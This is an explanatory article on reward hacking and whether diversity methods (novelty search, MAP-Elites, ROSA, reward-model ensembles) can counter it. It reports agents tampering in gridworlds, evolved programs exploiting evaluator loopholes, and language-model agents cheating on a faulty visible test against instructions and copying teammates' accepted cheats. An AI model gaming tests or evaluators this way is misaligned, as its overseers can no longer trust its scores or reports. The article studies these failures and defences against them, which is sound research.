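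### Varied tokens, same strategy

Çağatan and Zhao suspect that entropy bonuses fail here because they encourage variation in single tokens, while the agent needs to commit to a different course of action over many steps. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens of reasoning before each move and, at every token, chooses at random between two equally suitable words. This adds 100 × ln 2 ≈ 69 to the total entropy, even if the move is always the same. Choosing at random between two strategies at the start of an episode adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69, once. If the bonus counts every token equally, it is 100 times as large for rewording the reasoning before a single move as for having a second strategy.

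Randomness in individual moves doesn't help much either. If another strategy requires eight unusual moves in a row, and the agent makes each with a probability of 10%, it completes the sequence on average once in 100 million attempts. Usually it makes one unusual move and then returns to its usual strategy, so training almost never compares the two. An agent that chose the other strategy at the start of one episode in ten, and stuck to it, would provide that comparison regularly, even though nearly all its moves would be predictable.

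## Keeping a population of different behaviours

An agent that commits to one strategy per episode produces more varied behaviour for training to compare than one that varies single moves. A population goes further by giving each strategy its own policy. Evolutionary algorithms start with a population of many random neural networks, let each act in the environment and score it. They then replace low scorers with mutations, which are slightly altered copies of high scorers. Usually the score is the proxy reward, so the population drifts towards whatever earns the most. Diversity methods either change the score or restrict which policies compete with each other.

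### Searching for novelty alone

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, take the most radical option and ignore the reward. Their method, novelty search, scores a policy by how much its behaviour differs from what the search has already found:

1. Run the policy and record its behaviour descriptor.
2. Find the k nearest descriptors in the current population and in an archive of earlier policies that were unusual when they appeared.
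3. Score the policy by its average distance to these neighbours.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold, add the policy to the archive permanently.
5. Breed the next policies from those with the highest scores.

In symbols, the novelty of a policy with descriptor x is

novelty(x) = (1/k) × Σ distance(x, neighbour i).

In the tomato garden, the descriptor could be the number of plants watered and the number of tiles visited. If the search has seen three agents in the bucket, at (0, 5), (0, 6) and (0, 7), and one gardener at (12, 30), and k is 2, then another agent in the bucket, at (0, 8), gets a novelty of 1.5. A second gardener at (10, 28) gets about 13, and an agent that wanders around without watering anything, at (0, 30), gets 17.5. Novelty search therefore gives a low score to another agent in the bucket, but it scores the wanderer above the second gardener.

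Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated wheeled robots in two mazes. Robots that finished closer to the goal received a higher reward, and the descriptor was the robot's final position. Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal, and in the harder one the robot had to move well away from the goal before reaching it. They ran each method 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

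| Maze | Selection by reward | Selection by novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, runs solved | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Medium, average evaluations needed | 56,334 | 18,274 | – |
| Hard, runs solved | 3 | 39 | 4 |

In the hard maze, selecting by reward was no better than selecting at random. A robot that finished in a dead end near the goal scored well, so the search kept breeding from it. Under novelty search, a robot scored well if it finished somewhere new, even if that was farther from the goal, so the hundredth robot to finish in the same dead end got almost no reward.

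Novelty search needs an environment that limits the range of possible behaviours. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, robots could end up somewhere new every time by driving into open space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for selection by reward. The descriptor also matters, though it can be coarse. Novelty search still worked when it could distinguish only 16 regions of the maze, although it needed about three times as many evaluations. But when the descriptor was the reward itself, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Robots at the same distance from the goal then counted as identical, even if they were on opposite sides of it.

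### Novelty in deep networks

The networks that solved the hard maze had only about 33 connections on average. Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied novelty search to deep networks. They used evolution strategies, which try many small random changes to a network's weights and move the weights in the direction of the changes that scored best. They compared four scores: reward alone, novelty alone, an equal mix of the two, and an adaptive mix that starts with reward alone and gives novelty more weight when progress stalls.

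In one task, a simulated humanoid earned reward for walking in one direction, with a three-sided enclosure just ahead of it. When trained on reward alone, it got stuck in the enclosure in every run. When trained on novelty alone, it got around the enclosure but made slow progress. The equal mix of reward and novelty did better, and the adaptive mix did best.

They also trained agents on 12 Atari video games. The table shows median scores over five runs for four of them.

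| Game | Reward alone | Novelty alone | Equal mix | Adaptive mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 960 | 1,045 | 2,330 | 960 |
| Frostbite | 367 | 250 | 2,979 | 3,785 |
| Alien | 3,284 | 1,125 | 2,186 | 4,846 |
| Zaxxon | 9,885 | 1,762 | 6,723 | 7,303 |

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine. Agents trained on reward alone sank to the bottom, shot fish and never came up for air, because surfacing means giving up points for a while. Agents trained on novelty alone learned to surface in all five runs, but shot poorly. Agents trained with the adaptive mix also got stuck at the bottom because the weights changed too rarely, but they matched the equal mix once Conti and colleagues made the weights adjust five times as often. Novelty can also lower scores when there is no trap to escape. In Alien and Zaxxon, the equal mix scored about a third less than reward alone.

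The rewards in these experiments are only mildly flawed, although the results are often the starting point for using diversity against flawed rewards. The maze reward misleads the search along the way but is highest at the goal, so the robot with the most reward is also the one the designer wants. In Seaquest, too, surfacing for air eventually earns more points. In reward hacking, however, the policy with the most proxy reward is the wrong one. Novelty search might still find the intended policy, but it doesn't select for improvements to that policy, and the reward can't be used to identify it.

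### Competition among similar policies

Quality-diversity algorithms do use the reward, but only to compare policies that behave alike. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) describes the aim as finding the best policy in every region of behaviour space. All regions count equally, including those where even the best policy earns little reward. Such algorithms might help against reward hacking because a policy that does the task properly doesn't have to outscore a hack that behaves differently to be kept.

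Novelty search with local competition, the earliest of these algorithms, scores each policy on its novelty and on the share of its nearest neighbours in behaviour space that earn less reward. A policy that beats 15 of its 20 nearest neighbours scores 0.75 on the second measure, whether those neighbours earn around 10 points or around 50. The algorithm is more likely to breed from policies that no other policy beats on both scores.

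MAP-Elites is simpler. It divides behaviour space into a grid of cells and keeps one policy per cell:

1. Generate some random policies and place each in the cell that matches its descriptor.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and mutate the policy in it.
3. Run the new policy, and record its descriptor and its reward.
4. If the matching cell is empty or its occupant earned less, put the new policy there. Otherwise discard it.
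5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose the cells in the tomato garden depend only on the number of plants watered, and the search finds these four policies in this order. The numbers are invented.

| Policy | Plants watered | Proxy reward | True reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless gardener | 12 | 11 | 11 | Fills an empty cell |
| Agent in the bucket | 0 | 54 | 3 | Fills another empty cell |
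| Careful gardener | 12 | 15 | 15 | Replaces the careless gardener |
| Gardener who finishes in the bucket | 12 | 30 | 10 | Replaces the careful gardener |

A search for reward alone would have favoured the agent in the bucket over both gardeners. MAP-Elites keeps the careful gardener despite the bucket agent's higher reward, but would replace it with a cheat that waters the same number of plants and earns more reward.

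Pugh and colleagues distinguish descriptors that are aligned with quality from those that are not. A robot's final position in a maze is aligned, since a robot that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the goal. The direction it faces at various times is unaligned, because a search can find every combination of directions without solving the maze. They note that the interesting variety in most applications is unaligned, and that an earlier study found unaligned descriptors often slowed the discovery of good solutions. To guard against reward hacking, a descriptor would have to be aligned with the true reward, which the designer has trouble measuring.

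### From a diverse population to a safe policy

The case for diverse populations as a safeguard rests on three premises:

1. The search finds a policy that does the task as intended.
2. It keeps this policy even though hacks earn more.
3. Someone can pick this policy out from among the hacks.

MAP-Elites keeps the intended policy if and only if no hack in the same cell earns more proxy reward. The proxy therefore doesn't have to rank the intended policy above every hack, as it does in ordinary training, but the descriptor must place any hack that earns more in a different cell. A designer who doesn't know what the hacks look like can't be sure that it will.

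### Two gridworlds with a hidden safety score

In *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation*, Nilsen (2021) tested the idea in two of the gridworlds by Leike and colleagues. In one, the tomato garden, an agent in the bucket can earn up to 54.19 on Nilsen's scale, while agents trained on the true reward earn around 15.

The other was Rocks and Diamonds. At each step, the agent earns 1 point if a diamond is in the goal area and loses 1 for each rock there. One switch reverses the sign for rocks, and another reverses it for the diamond. An agent that only pushes the diamond into the goal area earns at most 93 points, all legitimate. If it instead flips the rock switch and then pushes in the diamond and all three rocks, it can earn 300, although its true reward is negative.

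Nilsen compared NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that selects by reward, with three diversity algorithms: novelty search, novelty search with local competition, and MAP-Elites. Each ran ten times per world, with a million evaluations per run, and none had access to the true reward, which Nilsen calls the safety score. The diversity algorithms each ran with two kinds of descriptor.

- The task-specific descriptors were the final positions of the diamond and rocks in one world, and the numbers of plants watered and tiles visited in the other.
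- The generic descriptor was the list of all 100 moves, which requires no knowledge of the task. A grid over 100 dimensions would be impossibly large, so MAP-Elites used the number of moves in each of the four directions instead.

The table shows the highest true reward in the final populations.

| Algorithm | Descriptor | Rocks and Diamonds | Tomato garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEAT | none | about 0 | about 5 |
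| Novelty search | task-specific | 93, but lost in some runs | better than NEAT |
| Local competition | task-specific | 93 in every run | close to 15, but not reliably |
| MAP-Elites | task-specific | 93 in every run | close to 15, but not reliably |
| Novelty search | generic | no good policies | about 10 |
| Local competition | generic | 93 in many runs | about 10 |
| MAP-Elites | generic | 93 in most runs | about 10 |

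NEAT kept no safe policy with a high true reward in any run. It maintains diversity by dividing its population into species and protecting small ones, but it defines species by network structure, and networks with different structures can behave the same way. The best members of every species ended up with much the same hack.

In every run in both worlds, both quality-diversity algorithms kept some policies that did the task as intended when they used task-specific descriptors. This is the best evidence for the safety argument, but much of the result is due to the descriptors. In Rocks and Diamonds, the descriptor records the objects that determine the true reward, though not whether the agent touched a switch. An agent that ends with the diamond in the goal area and the rocks elsewhere has usually done what the designer wanted. A hack could hardly score higher in that cell, because its extra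 points come from rocks in the goal area. The intended policy therefore stays in that cell for as long as the search runs.

The tomato descriptor gives the method even more help, since the number of plants watered almost directly measures the true reward. Nilsen argues that a human supervisor would naturally look at this number, but concedes that the descriptor may be unrealistically specific to the task. A designer who can count watered plants could also put the count into the reward, and then the agent would earn nothing extra by using the bucket.

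Even with this help, the algorithms did not reliably find the best gardeners. Nilsen suggests that the hack was so easy that there was little pressure on the search to develop the more capable agents that good watering requires. Agents that watered the same number of plants and then went to the bucket may also have replaced good gardeners in their cells. Because plants dry out at random, a mediocre policy can also take over a cell after one lucky episode.

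The effect of using generic descriptors differed between the two worlds. In Rocks and Diamonds, the best true rewards with generic and task-specific descriptors did not differ significantly for either quality-diversity algorithm. In the tomato garden, every individual in the final populations of novelty search with local competition was tampering, in all ten runs. Their lists of moves differed, as the algorithm required, but all led to the bucket. MAP-Elites kept a more varied population, with an average proxy reward of almost 30, compared with 54 for novelty search with local competition, but none of its policies watered well either. Its descriptor limited the range of behaviours it could keep, since the four counts must add up to 100 and so fewer than a tenth of the 10,000 cells can ever be filled.

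Nilsen attributes the contrast to how hard the hacks are to learn. In Rocks and Diamonds, the best hack takes more skill than the task itself, so the search finds honest solutions on the way to it. In the tomato garden, every algorithm that used the reward reached the maximum proxy reward within the first 100 evaluations. Generic diversity therefore failed where the hack was easy to learn, which is where a designer would need it most.

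In Rocks and Diamonds, average proxy reward rose and average true reward fell throughout the runs of both quality-diversity algorithms. The best policy in the population still scored 93 at the end when the descriptors were task-specific, but with generic descriptors, hacks gradually replaced safe policies too. Stopping early would have preserved more safe policies, but a designer who could see only the proxy reward would have no reason to stop, because it rose steadily.

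### Finding the safe policy

A population that contains one honest policy and hundreds that cheat is useful only if someone can find the honest one. The obvious way is to rank the policies by proxy reward, test them from the top and discard every one that cheats. This works well if the test is perfect. An honest policy's proxy reward equals its true reward in these worlds, so the first honest policy on the list is also the best one.

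A later demonstration applied this procedure to the final populations of the two quality-diversity algorithms with task-specific descriptors, and found in every population a safe policy that performed well. However, it counted a policy as safe if its proxy and true reward were equal in three evaluations. This check requires the true reward, which a designer with a flawed reward does not have.

The ranking becomes a problem when the test is imperfect, because hacks earn more than honest policies and so rank above them. Suppose 500 hacks rank above the best honest policy and the test has a 1% chance of missing each one. The chance that it catches all 500 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the procedure will almost certainly select a hack.

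This calculation assumes that the test's errors are independent. If the 500 hacks are variations on one trick that the test detects, it will catch them all. But if the test always misses one kind of hack, a single example near the top of the list is enough to make the procedure fail. A more diverse population contains more kinds of honest policy, but probably also more kinds of hack, and the designer has to recognise every kind that ranks above the policy they are looking for.

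A designer who has a good test could also use it during training, by giving no reward to policies that fail it. An archive still saves a second training run when someone discovers the hack only afterwards, which matters if training is expensive. It also lets the designer keep the test out of the search. A search that makes a million attempts against a test is far more likely to find its gaps than a designer who applies it to a few thousand finished policies. But the archive complements a test for cheating and can't replace one.

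### Archives of programs

The same algorithms now help language models write programs. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, as described in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a language model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator scores the result, and good programs go into a database that uses methods like MAP-Elites to stay varied. The descriptors may be properties such as program length and code complexity, which are easy to compute. But a hack can be short or long, simple or complicated, so hacks can have the top score in cells across the grid.

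Users of these systems report hacks. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls this a "cheating phenomenon". In some problems, for example, a function had to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator checked it only at certain points, which left loopholes between them. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for a function that tracks progress in simplifying a geometric object. In early runs, candidates exploited information that changes with time anyway, such as the number of certain by-products created so far. AlphaEvolve could change only the function and not the evaluation code, which leaves fewer ways to cheat. This hack was still possible because the function's input data inadvertently included the time-dependent information.

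In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open system of the same type, to find rules for shrinking the memory that a language model builds up while it reads a long text. A good rule discards most of the entries with little loss of accuracy. One mutation removed the code that limited how many entries to keep. The program then kept everything and got an artificially high score, since a model that discards nothing loses no accuracy.

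Poudel and colleagues responded by tightening the evaluator. For rules that choose entries one by one, a program must return exactly the permitted number of entries, without duplicates. The evaluator rejects programs that fail this requirement as invalid instead of giving them a low score. In an archive that keeps the best program per cell, a low score isn't enough to exclude a program, because it can still occupy an empty cell.

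Somebody has to notice the problem before they can write such a check. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints to specify to get valid solutions. Some programs raised the score without working, for example by returning an unexpected type of data that tricked the evaluator.

### When members copy one another

A large population gives more protection if its members fail independently. Suppose each of ten policies has a 50% chance of cheating. If they are independent, all ten cheat in about one case in a thousand, but if nine of them copy the first, all ten cheat half the time.

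Members of an evolved population are never fully independent, because they descend from one another. A mutated copy of an agent that tampers will often tamper too. In archives of programs, members can also influence later ones more directly. *GAE* (2026) explains that OpenEvolve puts the parent program and some of the highest-scoring programs into the prompt from which the language model writes the next one. A hack that gets a high score therefore becomes an example for its successors. OpenEvolve also divides its archive into islands that evolve separately, but programs occasionally migrate between them.

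*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to measure how strongly language models respond to such examples. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass this test, but agents could submit an honest program or report the fault. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone.

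In other experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, which labelled each program as accepted if it passed the visible tests. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents seem to treat the example partly as permission to cheat. Even with an empty record, one sentence explaining that the system accepts programs that pass the visible tests raised cheating from 4 to 30 of 68 agents.

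Rejecting a cheat isn't enough, because the example also shows later agents how to cheat. When an AI reviewer judged the programs, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. This is a problem for any archive that marks hacks as failures but leaves them where the language model can read them.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw its six neighbours' latest programs without any labels. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, a quarter of the total. When the honest agents stayed silent, their presence did not stop cheating from spreading. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from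 the honest agents held cheating to 12%. In smaller teams, warnings helped much less once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted.

This evidence comes from agents that read each other's work, and it doesn't carry over directly to every population. The models' weights never changed, so the agents had not learned to cheat in any lasting sense. On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Evolved networks in a gridworld can't read each other's code, so the population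 can lose its variety only through selection and descent.

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether agents are copying each other or share a tendency to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), discusses a swarm of AI agents in which undesired behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. It cautions that the strength of the spread is unclear, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Copying and a shared tendency have much the same consequence for a designer who relies on variety, because agents built on the same model may find the same hack without any contact. A population of a hundred would then make far fewer than a hundred independent attempts.

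The explanations call for different remedies. Separating the members prevents copying but does nothing about a tendency they share. Using different models might help with a shared tendency, while training members to be incompatible can lead them to sabotage each other. Vaid suggests countering copying by labelling a program as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheating programs from the record would stop the spread.

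## Diversity as a response to uncertainty about the reward

Repulsion, entropy bonuses and archives all add variety to an objective that doesn't otherwise favour it. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues instead argue that designers often don't know the true reward exactly, and that varied behaviour is then the rational response. Suppose someone asks an assistant to name a café, and 70% of people who word the request this way want a witty name, while 30% want an elegant one. An assistant that may suggest two names should offer one of each, even without a bonus for variety. An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), shows that policies trained with an entropy bonus are optimal for certain problems with an uncertain reward.

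### Scoring the best of several answers

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues call their objective ROSA, for Randomized Objectives, Set Actions. The designer supplies several reward functions and weights each by the probability that it is the right one. The policy answers the same prompt n times, independently. Under each reward function only the best of the n answers counts, and ROSA averages these best scores:

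ROSA score = Σ weight(R) × average of max(R(answer 1), …, R(answer n)).

During training, each answer is credited with the amount by which the best score would fall without it. Suppose the policy suggests two witty names and an elegant one. Neither witty name earns credit, because if one were removed, the other would still satisfy the reward function for wit. The elegant name is the only one that satisfies the other reward function, so it earns 0.3. If the policy had suggested one witty, one elegant and one useless name, they would have earned 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Answers of one kind therefore earn less as they become more common.

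The theory covers a single choice per prompt. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) studies the same objective under the name ReMax and extends it to games, where an agent can't easily return to a state and try again. It replaces the retries with learned estimates of each action's value. On a set of small Atari-like games, agents trained this way did better than agents trained with an entropy bonus.

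### Why averaging the rewards loses the effect

ROSA needs both several reward functions and several answers. If the designer averages the reward functions before training, a witty name earns 0.7 and an elegant one 0.3, so the best policy always suggests a witty one. Scoring the best of n answers on this averaged reward does not encourage variety, because n witty names already get the highest possible score. Drawing a new reward function at random for each single answer does not help either, because the draws average out to the same reward.

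In the worst case, averaging reward functions cancels them out. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues trained a small network to continue a list of integers under two opposed reward functions. One gave +1 if all the new numbers had the same parity as the last number in the prompt, and −1 if all had the opposite parity. The other reversed the signs. The average is zero for every answer, so the network learned nothing from ordinary training. Under ROSA, a set with one answer of each kind scores 1 on both functions, and the network learned to produce both kinds.

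*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested the two ingredients separately on language models. Its method is a special case of ROSA for rewards with several components, such as citing the right passages and giving the right answer. It draws random weights for the components and scores the best of three answers under each draw. Unlike in ROSA, the model writes the three answers one after another in a single output. The table gives the reward of the best of 30 answers, under the fixed weights that ordinary training uses, and the spread, the average distance between the answers' component scores.

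| Training | Reading questions: best of 30 | Spread | Maze: best of 30 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.423 | 0.634 | 0.714 | 0.905 |
| Fixed weights, one answer | 0.728 | 0.054 | 0.432 | 0.003 |
| Random weights, one answer | 0.728 | 0.061 | 0.432 | 0.090 |
| Fixed weights, three answers | 0.633 | 0.814 | 0.436 | 0.187 |
| Random weights, best of three | 0.832 | 0.587 | 0.593 | 1.006 |

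Random weights alone made almost no difference, but combined with best-of-three scoring they gave the best result of any training method in the table on both tasks. In the maze, however, no trained model matched the untrained model's best of 30 attempts, so even this method lost some useful variety there.

### How a diversity bonus can favour a worse policy

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues also object that diversity bonuses can rank a poor but varied policy above a good one. One common bonus multiplies each answer's reward by the share of the other sampled answers that differ from it. Suppose answers A and B are right and C is wrong. For ROSA, suppose there are four samples and two equally weighted reward functions, one that accepts only A and one that accepts only B.

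| Policy | Right answers | Score with bonus | ROSA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% A, 50% B | 100% | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 95% A, 5% B | 100% | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| 25% A, 25% B, 50% C | 50% | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| 50% A, 50% C | 50% | 0.25 | 0.47 |

Both objectives rank the even mix of right answers first. But with the bonus, the policy that nearly always answers A comes last, behind two policies that are wrong half the time.

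Other versions of the bonus make even the best policy give wrong answers. One multiplies the set's average reward by the average difference within it. With four samples, its best policy answers C about 9% of the time, because an occasional wrong answer increases variety more than it reduces reward. If the designer instead adds the bonus to the reward, the result depends on the bonus's weight. In this example, the best policy includes wrong answers once the weight exceeds 1, while a very small weight may do nothing to prevent collapse.

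Under ROSA, replacing a wrong answer with a right one always raises the score. With the first bonus, it can lower it. For example, going from 50% A and 50% C to 95% A and 5% C lowers the score from 0.25 to about 0.05. But ROSA does not always rank suboptimal policies correctly by their rewards, though GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues say it does. In the table, the policy that is wrong half the time but covers A and B evenly scores 0.68, higher than the 0.59 for the policy that is never wrong but rarely answers B.

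### How the weights set the split

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues derive the best policy for the case in which each reward function accepts exactly one kind of answer, and no two accept the same kind. In the café example, let p be the probability that the policy suggests a witty name. At least one of n names is then witty with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, and at least one is elegant with probability 1 − p^n, so

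ROSA score = 0.7 × [1 − (1 − p)^n] + 0.3 × [1 − p^n].

Setting the slope to zero gives the best odds of a witty name:

p / (1 − p) = (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/(n − 1)).

With two samples, the odds are 7 to 3, so the policy suggests witty names 70% of the time and elegant ones 30%. With three samples, the odds are the square root of 7/3, or about 1.53, which gives a split of roughly 60 to 40. With eight samples, the split is 53 to 47. Extra samples of the more likely kind soon become redundant, so the policy does better by covering the other kind more often. If the weights are equal, the split is even for any n above one.

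With more than two reward functions, the best policy may ignore the least likely ones. It covers the k functions with the largest weights w, and produces the answer that function i accepts with probability

p_i = 1 − (k − 1) × w_i^(−1/(n − 1)) / Σ_j w_j^(−1/(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over those k functions and k is the largest number for which all the probabilities are positive. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and two samples, the policy splits two to one between the first two kinds and never produces the third. With four samples, the split is about 51, 38 and 11%.

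### When one reward function accepts a hack

Suppose one of the two reward functions accepts only a hack and the other accepts only the intended behaviour, but the designer doesn't know which is which. A policy that only maximises the averaged reward always produces the behaviour accepted by the function with the larger weight.

| Weight of the flawed function | Training | Intended behaviour, single answer | At least one intended answer in the set |
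|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Plain maximisation | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | ROSA, two samples | 70% | 91% |
| 0.3 | ROSA, three samples | 60% | 94% |
| 0.7 | Plain maximisation | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | ROSA, two samples | 30% | 51% |
| 0.7 | ROSA, three samples | 40% | 78% |

When the flawed function has a weight of 0.3, a policy trained by plain maximisation never uses the hack, while one trained with ROSA uses it 30 or 40% of the time. At a weight of 0.7, plain maximisation leads to the hack every time, and ROSA limits it to 70 or 60%. ROSA therefore reduces the harm when the designer's best guess was wrong, but does worse than plain maximisation when that guess was right.

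Whether ROSA does better than plain maximisation depends on how people use the answers. If the weights are accurate, the function with weight 0.7 is the right one in 70% of cases. When people take a single answer, plain maximisation gives them the intended behaviour 70% of the time, while ROSA with two samples does so only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. When they can look at both answers and recognise the good one, ROSA gives them one 79% of the time, and plain maximisation still 70%. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues claim that ROSA brings diversity without sacrificing expected reward. This holds when the competing answers are equally likely to be right, but not in general.

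A low weight can also leave the intended behaviour out altogether. In the example with three reward functions, if those with weights of 0.6 and 0.3 each rewarded a different hack, a policy trained with two samples would never do what the designer wanted.

### Eight judges, some of them wrong

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues tested ROSA with unreliable graders. They trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics problems and gave each problem a panel of eight judges. Each judge had a target answer and awarded 1 point if the model's answer matched it. Only six, three or one of the eight judges had the right target, and the learner wasn't told which.

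The researchers compared ROSA with ordinary training and with two pessimistic baselines, which give an answer less reward when the judges disagree about it. One baseline uses the lowest of the eight scores, and the other uses the average score minus the standard deviation. ROSA was more robust to the bad judges than all three. The ROSA-trained models also had higher pass@k on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition that was not part of the training data.

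The pessimistic baselines were unlikely to do well in this test. The table shows the reward each method gives to the right answer. An answer that no judge accepts gets 0 in every column.

| Judges with the right target | Average | Average minus standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 3 of 8 | 0.375 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.21 | 0 |

If any two of the eight judges have different targets, no answer can satisfy them all, so the lowest score is always zero and provides no training signal. Subtracting the standard deviation works only while more than half the judges accept the right answer. When fewer than half accept it, it scores worse than an answer that every judge rejects. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about pessimism with judges that give graded scores and mostly agree.

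The lead over ordinary training is more informative, but the theory of the best policy doesn't explain it. With six correct judges and two wrong ones that have different targets, the best ROSA policy for eight samples would give the right answer only 44% of the time, whereas the best policy for the averaged reward would always give it. One possible explanation is that the model couldn't learn the wrong targets. If they follow no pattern, satisfying a bad judge on one problem doesn't help on the next, so the bad judges only add noise. With a hack, the same trick keeps working. The experiment shows that ROSA tolerates random errors, but it is weaker evidence that ROSA would limit a systematic exploit.

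### A distribution without the true reward

ROSA can hedge only between the reward functions the designer supplies. In the setting of the proofs, the best policy produces only behaviour that at least one of these functions rewards. If they all reward the same hack and nothing else, ROSA leads to the same policy as plain reward maximisation.

Errors that all reward functions share are common in practice. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and turned each into five reward models per task. The 25 reward models for each task were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when used to pick the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time on two of the three tasks. Combining five reward models reduced hacking, more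 so when they came from different pretraining runs.

Some hacks still received high rewards from every member. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, models trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts. Neither ROSA nor a pessimistic rule would help, because both rely on disagreement between members. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues found the same limit on a dataset of chatbot answers, where the five components of the reward nearly always agreed and their method had no advantage in the reward of the best answer.

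Adding reward functions widens the distribution but also gives the policy more targets to exploit. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues used four reward functions that each accepted only correct answers within a different length range. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA covered all four ranges with the same overall accuracy. They had hoped that long answers would be more detailed and didactic, but the one they show evaluates (1 + 2i)6 − 3i in 4,245 characters, mostly by repeating the calculation and listing uses of complex numbers.

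### Someone has to choose

Scoring the best of several answers makes sense only if somebody can later pick that answer. Nishimori and colleagues state that without a chance to retry, the rational choice is the action that currently looks best. A programmer can run ten candidate programs against a set of tests, and a chemist can screen many molecules, but a controller that sets a patient's insulin dose cannot retry. Consistent with this, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues found that ordinary training solved more programming problems with a single attempt, while their method solved more with many.

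As with a diverse population, the person choosing also needs a way to tell the intended behaviour from the hack, using information that the training reward didn't contain. Suppose the flawed function has a weight of 0.7 and ROSA offers two answers. If the designer picks between them using the same weighted average of the two functions, they will pick the hack whenever it is in the set, which happens 91% of the time. The intended behaviour is in 51% of sets, but the designer will pick it in only 9% of sets.

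### Avoiding disputed behaviour instead

Pessimism responds to the same uncertainty by avoiding behaviour on which the reward functions disagree. Suppose six of eight judges give the intended behaviour 1 point and the hack 0, while the other two do the reverse. All eight give 0.5 to a dull but acceptable alternative, such as a short, cautious answer.

| Training | Six judges favour the intended behaviour | Six judges favour the hack |
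|---|---|---|
| Average score | always intended | always the hack |
| ROSA, two samples | 75% intended, 25% hack | 25% intended, 75% hack |
| Lowest score | always dull | always dull |

The pessimistic policy gives a dull answer that never hacks the reward but never does what the designer wanted. ROSA's best policy never gives this answer, because one answer for each camp scores higher than a compromise. The dull answer is the better choice if a single hack could do serious harm, but the worse one if people can easily discard bad answers, because it makes no use of what the six correct judges preferred.

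ROSA is optimistic, because it rewards an action for what it might be worth. Nishimori and colleagues illustrate this with one action that is always worth 2 and another that is worth 1 on average but may be worth much more. If the second action is worth 10 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing, the best policy for two samples takes it about 31% of the time. This is useful to a designer looking for a breakthrough. But ROSA cannot distinguish such an action from a hack that one judge in ten vastly overrates, which a pessimistic rule would ignore.

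Training exploits the errors that favour the model. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model learned to explain decisions by naming the features they depended on. Training on an exact check raised its true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. With a weaker check of whether the named features were sufficient, the proxy score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. In one example late in training, the model named eight features when three determined the decision, which made the explanation trivially sufficient. Under a lowest-score rule, a second judge that penalised superfluous features would have exposed this. Under ROSA, the padded explanation would still have earned credit from the first judge.

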